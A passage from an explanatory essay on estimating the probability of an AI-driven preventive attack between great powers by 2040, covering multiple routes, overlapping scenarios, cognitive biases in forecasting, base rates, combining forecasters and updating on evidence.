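If Russia destroyed American data centres, China would take the lead, a problem that neither China nor the United States would face in attacking the other. Russia would be no safer unless it trusted Beijing much more than Washington. Attacking both countries would be far more dangerous. Attacking one makes most sense if it is so far ahead that stopping it would gain several years. Russia might also attack if its leaders thought the leading project was about to lose control of its AI, since a delay would then help Russia regardless of who took the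 lead next.

States well behind in AI can already hit data centres. TechRadar says that Iranian missiles struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and knocked some American military capabilities offline, but it gives no details of the damage or how long it lasted. The strike shows that data centres can be targets in wartime, but Iran wasn't trying to win or delay a race to AGI, so it is weak evidence about whether a country would start a war for that reason. For the running example, suppose the chance of a preventive attack by any outside country by the end of 2040 is 0.5%.

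### Taiwan's chip factories

A state could try to slow a rival's AI by attacking the factories that make its chips. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a winner-take-all contest could make a conflict between the United States and China more likely, possibly over Taiwan. A Chinese government that feared an American lead might bomb the factories, blockade the island or invade it. If China were ahead, an American government might want to destroy factories that supplied China.

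The main drawback for the attacker is that existing chips would keep working. Suppose that the leading state's computing power would otherwise double every year, that progress is proportional to computing power, and that an attack stops the supply of new chips completely. The leading state would then take about 19 months to fall six months behind where it would have been. After three years the delay would exceed 16 months. An attack on the factories would therefore be a poor way to stop a rival that was a few months from AGI, but it could delay a rival considerably over several years, because advanced factories take so long to replace.

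This makes it hard for the attacker to choose when to act. A government that waited until it was convinced the lead was decisive might be too late for a chip shortage to help, but attacking several years before AGI would mean risking a major war on a much less certain prediction. It might still attack early if it also wanted Taiwan for other reasons, but then the attack might not count as AI-driven under the example's rule about the main purpose.

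### Adding the routes together

Including these routes in a total requires widening the outcome to an overt preventive attack by any state, by the end of 2040, whose main purpose is to change or preserve who is ahead in AI. The new total and the old one are therefore probabilities of different outcomes.

Leaving Taiwan aside for a moment, the example has three routes: 1.16% for an attack by the lagging state, 1.5% for an attack to keep a monopoly, and 0.5% for an attack by an outside country. If no two of them can happen together, the probabilities add up:

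1.16% + 1.5% + 0.5% = 3.16%.

If the routes are independent, it is easier to start with the chance that none of them happens:

1 − (0.9884 × 0.985 × 0.995) = 3.13%.

The two totals are almost the same because independent events this improbable rarely happen together. Each is nearly three times the 1.16% for the lagging state alone. In this example, leaving out the other routes would cause a much larger error than choosing the wrong formula.

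The routes aren't independent, since fast AI progress would make several of them more likely. That shared cause mattered a lot in the five-step chain, but it makes little difference here. In the running example, there is an 18% chance that AGI nears by 2040 with a sharp acceleration. An extreme assumption would be that all three routes can occur only in that fast case and are independent within it. Their probabilities in the fast case are then 6.4%, 8.3% and 2.8%, the chance of at least one is 16.6%, and the overall total is 2.99%.

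Anything that makes events coincide has a large effect on the probability of a chain, where every step must happen, but a smaller effect on a list of routes, where only one must happen. If two routes tend to coincide, the total falls only because some futures contain two attacks instead of one, and there were few such futures to begin with. The total would fall much further only if the routes nearly always occurred together, and even then it could not go below 1.5%, the probability of the most likely route.

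A forecaster can also make the routes mutually exclusive by counting only the first attack. If the lagging state strikes and the leading state later attacks to protect its remaining lead, the forecaster counts the event only under the lagging state's route. Each route's probability must then be the chance that its attack comes first. With figures this small, the adjustment is smaller than the rounding error.

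### Counting the same attack twice

The three routes in the example differ by attacker, while "a war over Taiwan's chips" is defined by its target, so it overlaps with them. If China bombs the factories because it is behind, the attack belongs to the lagging state's route, which already includes such strikes in the running example. If China already has AGI and bombs them to keep the United States from getting it, the attack belongs to the monopoly route. A forecaster who adds 0.4% for Taiwan raises the total from 3.16% to 3.56% by counting attacks that the other figures should already cover.

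Thinking about Taiwan can still improve the estimate. A forecaster who had considered only missile strikes on American data centres might realise that the lagging state has another military option, and raise the probability of step four. Because this adjusts an existing step, the forecaster can ask how much the new option adds to it. It would add little if planners expected to have a good way to attack data centres anyway.

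Motives cause the same problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an attack caused by fear of domination and a 0.8% chance to one caused by fear that the rival will lose control of its AI. Leaders can have both fears at once. For two overlapping possibilities the rule is

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

If 0.6% of all futures contain an attack motivated by both fears, the total is 1.2%. Adding the two probabilities gives 1.8%, which is 50% too high. The overlap is large here because one attack can have both motives, whereas an attack by China and an attack by Russia are separate events.

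The safest lists divide attacks by a single feature, such as who strikes first, so that each attack belongs to only one route. Many lists instead collect people's suggestions, such as Taiwan, Russia and a crisis after a cyberattack, without anyone checking whether the same war could fall under all three.

### How detail inflates a judgement

Even when the routes on a list don't overlap, their total can be too high because the individual estimates are too high. Psychologists have found several reasons to expect such overestimates.

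In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) named the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination, then chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second description, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

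Some critics argue that people may read "bank teller" in that question as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Another experiment in the paper avoids this objection, and its subject is closer to preventive war. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each group saw only one version, so nobody had a reason to read the shorter one as excluding an invasion. The invasion gave the forecasters an explanation for the break in relations, which made it seem more than three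 times as likely.

A story about an AI-driven attack could have the same effect. "Russia attacks American data centres" seems very improbable. It becomes easier to believe if an analyst adds that a leaked report has convinced the Kremlin that its submarines will soon be visible from space. The leak is an extra condition, so the detailed version must be less probable than the general one. A forecaster who gives the detailed version a probability of 0.5%, and gives similar probabilities to four other stories about Russia, has probably overestimated the risk.

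Splitting a possibility into parts can raise the probability people assign to it, even if the parts don't tell a story. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged the same category in three parts, and their average answers of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% for the whole category, while the averages for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

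Tversky and Koehler explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)),

where *s* is the support. Listing the parts of a description reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid, so the parts together usually have more support than the whole.

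Steven Sloman, Yuval Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) later showed that listing unusual examples can instead lower people's probability estimates. People thought death from disease less likely if the description mentioned pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease". A list of far-fetched routes to war might therefore make war seem less likely to someone who judged the whole list at once. But the usual method is to give each route its own probability and add them, which is much closer to the earlier experiment on causes of death.

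People also pay too little attention to what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw six specific branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a branch for "all other problems". They gave that branch a probability of 7.8% on average. Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. To be consistent with the first group, they should have given "all other problems" 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%, and most of the missing probability went to the branches they could see. Car mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing.

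In the same experiments, adding detail to the branches had only a small effect, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. This suggests that listing a route to war separately may inflate its estimated probability more than describing it at length does. It also suggests that people may forget the other routes if they see only the five-step chain, but assign too much probability to each route if they see ten.

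Experts on politics make these mistakes too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, asked people to judge possible futures for Canada and Japan and to imagine in detail how each might come about. This led them to raise their probabilities for many of the outcomes they had imagined without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one, which is impossible. The effect was stronger among those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes had otherwise been the better forecasters, but their willingness to consider many possibilities probably contributed to the error.

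A planning team could easily repeat Tetlock's exercise by accident. It might spend a day each on a Chinese strike, an American strike and Taiwan, and agree on a probability at the end of each day, but set aside no day for the many ways the two countries might reach 2040 without attacking each other.

### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

The reverse multiple-stage fallacy is to make an event look likely by listing many routes to it and giving each too high a probability. The errors add up and push the total towards one, whereas in the multiple-stage fallacy they multiply along a chain of steps and push it towards zero.

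Suppose an analyst lists 20 routes to an AI-driven attack, treats them as independent, and gives each a very small probability. The total probability then depends almost entirely on what number the analyst considers very small.

| Probability of each route | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% |

Few people have evidence that could distinguish a 0.1% route from a 1% route, and many would be embarrassed to use a decimal for a scenario they had just invented. They write 1% because it feels like the smallest respectable figure. Doing this for 20 routes is enough to produce a total of 18%.

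Splitting one route into several has a similar effect. The example assigns a 1.5% probability to an attack by the leading state to keep its monopoly. An analyst could divide this route by target into attacks on data centres, power stations, chip factories, communications cables and laboratories. If each gets 1%, the total is 5%, more than three times the original figure, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the leading state's intentions. To keep the total at 1.5%, the five targets would have to average 0.3%.

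People seldom do this calculation openly. More often they say that a race to AGI could end in war in many ways, and leave the reader to conclude that war is likely. There may be many ways, but their number alone doesn't show that war is likely, because each could be very improbable. For example, a thousand routes with a probability of one in a million each give a total of 0.1%.

To show that the estimate is too high, a critic has to find a route whose probability is too high or two routes that overlap. As with the original fallacy, the number of items on the list is not enough.

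People may even underestimate the chance that at least one event on a list will happen if they don't calculate it. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) tested this in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* by offering people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. One bet required drawing a red marble in a single draw from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another required drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag in which 10% were red, with each marble returned before the next draw. Most people preferred the single draw, which had a 50% chance of winning, although the other bet had a 52% chance. They seem to have started from the 10% and adjusted too little for having seven draws.

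Bar-Hillel's bettors knew that each draw had a 10% chance, but someone forecasting war has to estimate the probability of each route. A forecaster who guesses the overall risk of an AI-driven attack might therefore underestimate it by not allowing for several routes. Listing the routes and adding their probabilities might instead give too high a total, because the forecaster may inflate each one. We can't tell from the experiments which error would be larger.

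### What the experiments imply for a multiplied chain

Bar-Hillel also offered a bet that, like a chain of steps, succeeded only if every event happened. All seven draws had to be red, from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red. Most people preferred this bet to the single draw at 50%, although its chance of winning was only 48% (0.9^7). They overestimated the chance that all seven draws would be red even though they had the numbers needed to calculate it.

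The bettors went wrong because they judged the whole sequence by feel, and multiplication would have given them the right answer. A forecaster who multiplies conditional probabilities cannot commit the conjunction fallacy, because no probability is above one, so each extra step either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. The Linda experiment is therefore a reason not to trust a general impression of how likely the story sounds, but it is not evidence that the running example's 1.16% is too high.

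But multiplication can't correct the numbers that go into it, and support theory suggests how those could be too high. When forecasters judge step five, they usually have a fairly detailed picture of leaders choosing force, while "leaders don't choose force" is a single phrase that covers everything else. Suppose that, in one forecaster's mind, an attack has one unit of support and holding back has four, so the judged probability is 1/5, or 20%. That estimate could change without any new evidence. Listing what the leaders might do instead, such as stealing the rival's model, sabotaging it with hackers, negotiating, or waiting, might raise the support for holding back to six and lower the probability to 14%. Listing several kinds of attack instead of the alternatives might double the support for an attack and raise the probability to 33%.

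If this kind of error makes each of the five probabilities 10% too high (0.22 instead of 0.2, for example), the product is 61% too high. Yudkowsky expects the opposite error, but both could affect the same forecaster. They might set the probability for step three too low because they can't imagine a Chinese government that truly fears superintelligence, and the one for step five too high because they can imagine the missiles so clearly.

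The size of these effects is also hard to apply to this estimate. In Istanbul, adding detail more than tripled a very small probability estimate. If detail had inflated the monopoly and outsider routes by as much, their combined 2% should be about 0.6%, and the total for all three routes would fall from 3.16% to about 1.8%. But three is not suitable as a standard correction, because the forecasters in Istanbul had just read an unfamiliar question and probably answered quickly. Many people also make fewer such errors when the question is about numbers of cases. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a health survey, the share of people who made the mistake fell from 65% to 25% when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description.

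None of these experiments tested the method itself, because no participant estimated a rare event's probability by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. They answered questions about marbles, car faults, causes of death and political events. A direct test would ask two groups of forecasters the same questions, with one group multiplying steps and the other judging the whole event, and compare both sets of estimates with what happened. The test would have to use more common events, such as border clashes or ceasefire collapses, because there are no outcomes to compare with for wars between nuclear powers.

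## Checking, combining and reporting the estimate

No AI-driven preventive war has happened, so an estimate like the running example's 1.16% chance of an attack can't be tested against past cases. But an analyst can check how much the estimate depends on its weakest guesses and whether it conflicts with other evidence. The calculations below use the example's invented numbers.

### The range

The lowest illustrative values for the five steps are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.03, which multiply to 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000. The highest are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 5.7%, or about one in 18. The high estimate is 1,260 times the low one, although no single step varies by more than a factor of seven.

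A forecaster could consistently reach the high total by giving step one a probability of 0.9 and being certain of the fast case. The low total of 0.0045% is harder to reach. A forecaster who gives step one 0.3 and is certain of the slow case gets 0.018%, four times as much, because the slow case puts the chance of a military option at 0.4. To reach the low total, the forecaster must also think that an attack could almost never be expected to cause a six-month delay.

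The range doesn't show which judgement matters most, but the forecaster can find out by starting from the example's own values and moving one step's value at a time to each end of that step's range.

| Step | Value in the example | Total with the step at its lowest | Total with the step at its highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI nears | 0.6 | 0.58% | 1.74% |
| 2. One state leads | 0.62 | 0.93% | 1.68% |
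| 3. The lead looks decisive | 0.361 | 0.32% | 2.25% |
| 4. A military option exists | 0.484 | 0.24% | 1.20% |
| 5. Leaders choose force | 0.178 | 0.20% | 1.30% |

Steps four and five can lower the total a lot but can barely raise it, because the example already puts them near the top of their ranges. Anyone who thinks the risk is well above 1.16% has to argue that leaders are more likely to be frightened than the example assumes, or that the upper limit for step five should be higher than 0.2.

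Changing the probability of one step alone is a little artificial, because steps can share a cause. If slower progress made leaders less likely to think a lead decisive, it would also make them less likely to attack. The forecaster can allow for this by changing the probability of the fast case instead. The total is 0.41% if that probability is 10%, and 2.3% if it is 60%.

### How errors combine

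The extreme totals assume that every step is wrong in the same direction. How likely that is depends on why the steps are wrong.

Suppose that each of five small probabilities is typically off by a factor of two, up or down. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln *P* = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃ + ln *p*₄ + ln *p*₅.

On this scale a factor of two is an error of ln 2, or 0.69. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the typical error of the sum is the square root of the sum of the squares:

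√5 × 0.69 = 1.55, and e^1.55 = 4.7.

The product is then typically off by a factor of 4.7. If the errors are fully shared, nothing cancels and they simply add up:

5 × 0.69 = 3.47, and e^3.47 = 2^5 = 32.

Most real cases lie between these. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the square root of 5 becomes the square root of 15, and the factor is about 15. Errors in the war chain are probably substantially correlated, since a forecaster who underestimates the speed of AI progress will tend to give estimates that are too low for steps one, two, three and five.

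A factor of 32 would still exaggerate the uncertainty in the running example, because its probabilities aren't all small. Step two has a probability of 0.62, and doubling that would exceed 1. It makes more sense to double or halve the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds of all five steps raises the overall probability from 1.16% to 6.0%, and halving them lowers it to 0.13%.

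The middle of such a range may be the wrong number to report. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of step five, that leaders choose force, is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2. The geometric midpoint is 0.1 (twice 0.05 and half of 0.2), but the forecaster's overall probability for the step is the ordinary average, 0.125. If all five steps have a similar spread and the errors are independent, the product of the averages is 1.25^5, or about three, times the product of the midpoints. A forecaster torn between two values for a step should therefore average them before multiplying the steps together, and report the range separately.

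### A direct estimate

Before building a chain, a forecaster should write down a direct estimate of the probability of the whole event, because it is hard to keep the chain's product from influencing that estimate once the product is known. It is even better to get the direct estimate from someone who hasn't seen the chain.

Suppose the direct estimate is 5% and the chain gives 1.16%. Before averaging them, the forecaster can work out what step probabilities would bring the chain to 5%. If only step five changes, leaders who have the fear and the means would have to attack 77% of the time, which few people would defend. If all five steps rise by the same proportion, each has to rise by about a third, to 0.80, 0.83, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.24. Those values look much more reasonable, so the forecaster might have set every step too low.

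The direct estimate also has weaknesses, partly because 2040 is a long way off. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that, as the forecast period lengthened, accuracy declined faster on topics where experts had no advantage even over shorter periods. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to recheck both.

### A base rate

History provides a rough comparison. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and nuclear-armed great powers have not fought a war with one another in the 77 years since. Nobody should conclude that the risk is zero, so statisticians add a small allowance. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known in advance, amounts to adding half a war and half a peaceful year to the record:

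(0 + 0.5) / (77 + 1) = 0.64% a year.

At that rate, the chance of at least one such war from any cause in the 14 years from 2027 to 2040 is about 9%. The comparable figure in the running example is 1.6%, which is the 3.13% chance that any state makes a preventive attack over AI multiplied by the 0.5 chance that the attack becomes a war. AI would then account for a bit less than a fifth of the historical risk. This is believable because the two countries most likely to fight could easily do so over Taiwan instead.

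This is a loose check, because the 9% could have been very different:

- Adding one whole war and one peaceful year, the same rule that gave 20% for past preventive attacks, gives 1.3% a year and 16% over the period.
- Counting all nuclear-armed states brings in the Kargil war of 1999 between India and Pakistan. With one war in the record, the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9% a year and 24% over the period.
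- Over the last few centuries, great powers fought each other about twice a century. That rate gives 25%, but most of those wars came before nuclear weapons.

The calculation also treats 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous years, and AGI didn't seem near in any of the 77 years. If AGI adds a new reason for war, the total risk could rise above anything in the record. The base rate is therefore most useful for challenging a chain that gives a high estimate, such as 30%, because anyone defending it would have to explain why AI alone is several times as dangerous as everything that has threatened peace since 1949. The base rate can't help us choose between estimates of 1.6% and 0.1%.

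### Current forecasts of great-power war

Forecasters who judge the present danger directly can take account of things the base rate leaves out. On Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which has drawn about 3,300 forecasters, the chance stood at 22% in early September 2026. Metaculus had shown 25% in June. In October 2025, 406 forecasters gave 10% on a question by Stevens (2021), *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*

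In September 2025, Metaculus showed two other forecasts beside a question by Barnett (2020), *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, which had closed in 2024. One gave a 2.5% chance of active warfare between the United States and China before 2027. The other gave April 2045 as the median date of the next great-power war, but came from only 19 people. It defined great powers by economic output, population or permanent membership of the UN Security Council.

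These forecasts cover different periods. The last column below converts each to 14 years by assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Question | Forecast | Same yearly risk over 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russia war before 2050 | 10% | 6% |
| World war before 2050 | 22% | 14% |
| US-China warfare before 2027 | 2.5% | 24% |
| Next great-power war | Median April 2045 | 39% |

The answers are hardly consistent. As expected, they make a world war less likely than a great-power war of any size, but the highest is six times the lowest, so a forecaster could easily pick a convenient comparison. The US-China figure is especially sensitive to small changes in the original forecast. If forecasters had given 1% instead of 2.5% for that short period, the 14-year equivalent would be 10%.

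All four converted figures are higher than the example's 1.6%, as they should be if they cover every cause of war. They can't be added to the 1.6%, because they already include some AI-driven wars. Metaculus lists the approach of AGI among the main factors raising the chance of a world war.

Surveys often produce more alarming numbers, but they measure something else. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight experts from 72 countries. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of them expected another world war within ten years. Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) reports that 70% expected conflict over Taiwan, up from 65% a year earlier.

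That 40% is a share of people, and the average probability respondents would give could differ from it. If the 40% who foresaw a world war each thought it 60% likely, and the others thought it 5% likely, the average would be 27%. The same caution applies to a United Nations survey with about 1,300 responses. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that 76% expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years. The UN report described its rankings as measures of perception.

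### Combining several forecasters

Suppose two forecasters judge a chain of four steps, and one gives every step a probability of 0.8 while the other gives every step 0.2. Their products are 41% and 0.16%, which average 20.6%. But if their answers are averaged at each step first, every step gets 0.5 and the product is 6.3%.

Averaging the products is usually better. Each forecaster has a consistent view of the world, and we don't know which of them is right. If the first step happens, the forecaster who gave it 0.8 looks four times as credible as the one who gave it 0.2, and should have more influence on the next step. With equal trust in the two at the start, the combined probabilities are:

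| Step | Weight on the 0.8 forecaster | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.765 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.791 |

These multiply to 20.6%, the average of the two products. The editor who uses 0.5 for every step has not updated on the earlier steps having occurred. This is the same mistake as ignoring the fast and slow cases, except that it involves two people's estimates rather than two possible futures.

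Averaging the forecasters' probabilities at each step can make sense if they have no consistent outlook and their errors are random. Suppose one gives 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Both products are 2.6%, while averaging the steps first again gives 6.3%. If the right answer at every step was near 0.5 and both people missed it by chance, 6.3% is closer to the truth. But on AI and war, people who expect rapid progress will tend to give high numbers at several steps, so disagreements between forecasters are unlikely to be random.

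The highest forecast dominates the average of the products, so nearly all of the 20.6% comes from one person, who might have been careless. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of a high outlier and gives 3.2% here. That could be sensible if the 41% looks like a mistake, but it also lets one very confident sceptic bring the estimate almost to zero. When the method of combining changes the answer this much, readers need to see both products.

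Forecasters may also disagree about what the steps should be. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, suggests filling in another person's decomposition with one's own probabilities and calculating the result. Two analysts of AI-driven war could exchange chains in this way. If one of them gets 1% from their own chain and 6% from the other's, that analyst's probabilities are inconsistent, which averaging the two analysts' estimates would not have revealed.

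### When splitting a question improves accuracy

Splitting the estimate into steps is worthwhile only if people judge the parts better than the whole. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives an expression for the random error in a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its component judgements, and compares it with the error in a direct estimate.

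Splitting an estimate into steps can reduce its error. Suppose people's judgements of middling probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points. Five independent steps at 50% each multiply to 3.1%, with a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points. Someone who judged the whole event directly, with the same 10-point error, could hardly tell 3% from 13%. The advantage disappears if people judge rare events much more precisely than common ones, or if their errors at different steps are strongly linked.

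The experiments support splitting an estimate into parts under certain conditions. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying parts. Multiplying was usually more accurate for very large and unfamiliar numbers, but often less accurate for smaller ones. Direct estimates of the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 1.9. For yearly Argentine immigration, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 4.9 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 47.

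MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold gain on the six large quantities, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from another. Dividing the factors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still substantial.

They list three conditions for success: the whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and errors in the parts should not be strongly correlated in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. AI-driven war meets the first condition. It meets the second only for some steps, since forecasters know much more about AI progress than about what a frightened government would do. The third is doubtful because shared causes could push the errors in the same direction. The experiment also dealt with large quantities rather than small probabilities, so the comparison is suggestive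 at best.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, repeats the warning about correlated errors and recommends trying several decompositions of the same problem. For an AI-driven attack, a second chain might combine the number of serious crises between the United States and China with the fraction of them that would lead to an attack over AI. This chain would use different evidence, so its errors might differ too.

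Splitting a question into cases has more direct support. In two experiments described in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event. The conditional answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the test. However, this method is closer to using fast and slow cases than to multiplying five steps, and the questions, unlike a forecast of war, had known answers.

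Recent studies of AI forecasters give mixed results. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions about world events and had an AI system research three to five subquestions for each. With subquestions, the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the system scored better in 94.4% of resampled data sets. But it researched the subquestions two days later than the main questions and gathered more information overall, so the extra research may have helped more than the splitting. The system also didn't multiply the answers to the subquestions.

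Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 ways of asking four AI models, all now outdated, to forecast 100 events. Telling the models to break an event into parts did not significantly change their accuracy. Telling them to start from a base rate seemed to help slightly, though this could have been chance, and telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts clearly worse. Telling a model to reason in a certain way is much weaker than working through a calculation, so these results are little evidence against estimating a probability as a chain of steps, though they suggest that the appearance of a formal method doesn't improve a forecast.

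Choosing the steps may be harder than it looks. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict which subquestions their own forecasts would differ on. They then generated many forecasts of each event and compared them in pairs. The predicted subquestions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. Before one basketball game, for example, a model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts differed over questions such as how often one team had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game.

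People may be better at this than the models were, and forecasts can differ on a point that the event doesn't depend on. Still, a team could have several members write out their full reasoning about an AI-driven attack before it chooses the steps. If most of them disagree about, say, whether the leading state's companies would obey their government, the five-step chain has no obvious place for the most important question.

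### Updating as steps happen

A chain with published steps is easy to update because the forecaster removes each step from the product once it happens. In the running example, the probability of an attack changes as follows.

| Steps that have happened | Illustrative probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16% |
| 1 | 1.93% |
| 1 and 2 | 3.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 8.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 17.8% |

The probability nearly triples when the lagging state's leaders conclude that the lead is decisive, and roughly doubles again if they have a military option. These figures already account for the growing likelihood of the fast case. A forecaster who used unconditional values for the last two steps would estimate 3.5% after step three, which is far too low.

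Outsiders may never learn for certain that step three has happened, so most updates will rest on partial evidence. Suppose the first two steps have happened and, in a leaked speech, the lagging state's leader calls the rival's AI a threat to national survival. If such a speech is three times as likely when the leaders think the lead is decisive as when they don't, the odds of step three triple, and its probability rises from 36% to 63%. If the speech reveals nothing else, the probability of an attack rises from 3.1% to 5.4%. Tripling the 3.1% itself would be a mistake, because the result, 9.3%, is higher than the 8.6% that would apply if step three were known to have happened.

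The estimate should also fall if years pass without AGI coming near. Suppose the example's 0.6 probability for step one is spread evenly over the 14 years. If AGI still isn't near at the end of 2036, the chance that it nears by the end of 2040 falls to 0.3. That alone halves the total to 0.58%, and the probabilities of the later steps should also fall because they would have less time to happen.

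Forecasters can decide in advance which events would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding such events in the debate over AI risk. Experts using the method draw up simplified Bayesian networks of informative forecasting questions. A good question for the war chain would have an answer that outsiders can observe within a year or two. One example might be whether the leading state starts moving its data centres underground, since this bears on both the lagging state's fears and its military options.

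### What a published estimate should disclose

Anyone who publishes an estimate of AI-driven war should state:

- the outcome, including the states, the deadline, and whether it means an attack or a war
- the exact wording of each step, with its probability given the earlier steps and the reasons for it
- a range for each step, and whether the errors are likely to be shared
- the causes that affect several steps, and how the calculation allows for them
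- the routes to war that the estimate leaves out
- any direct estimate made before the chain, and the base rate used for comparison
- each forecaster's own total, and the method of combining them
- the date of the estimate, and the events that would raise or lower it
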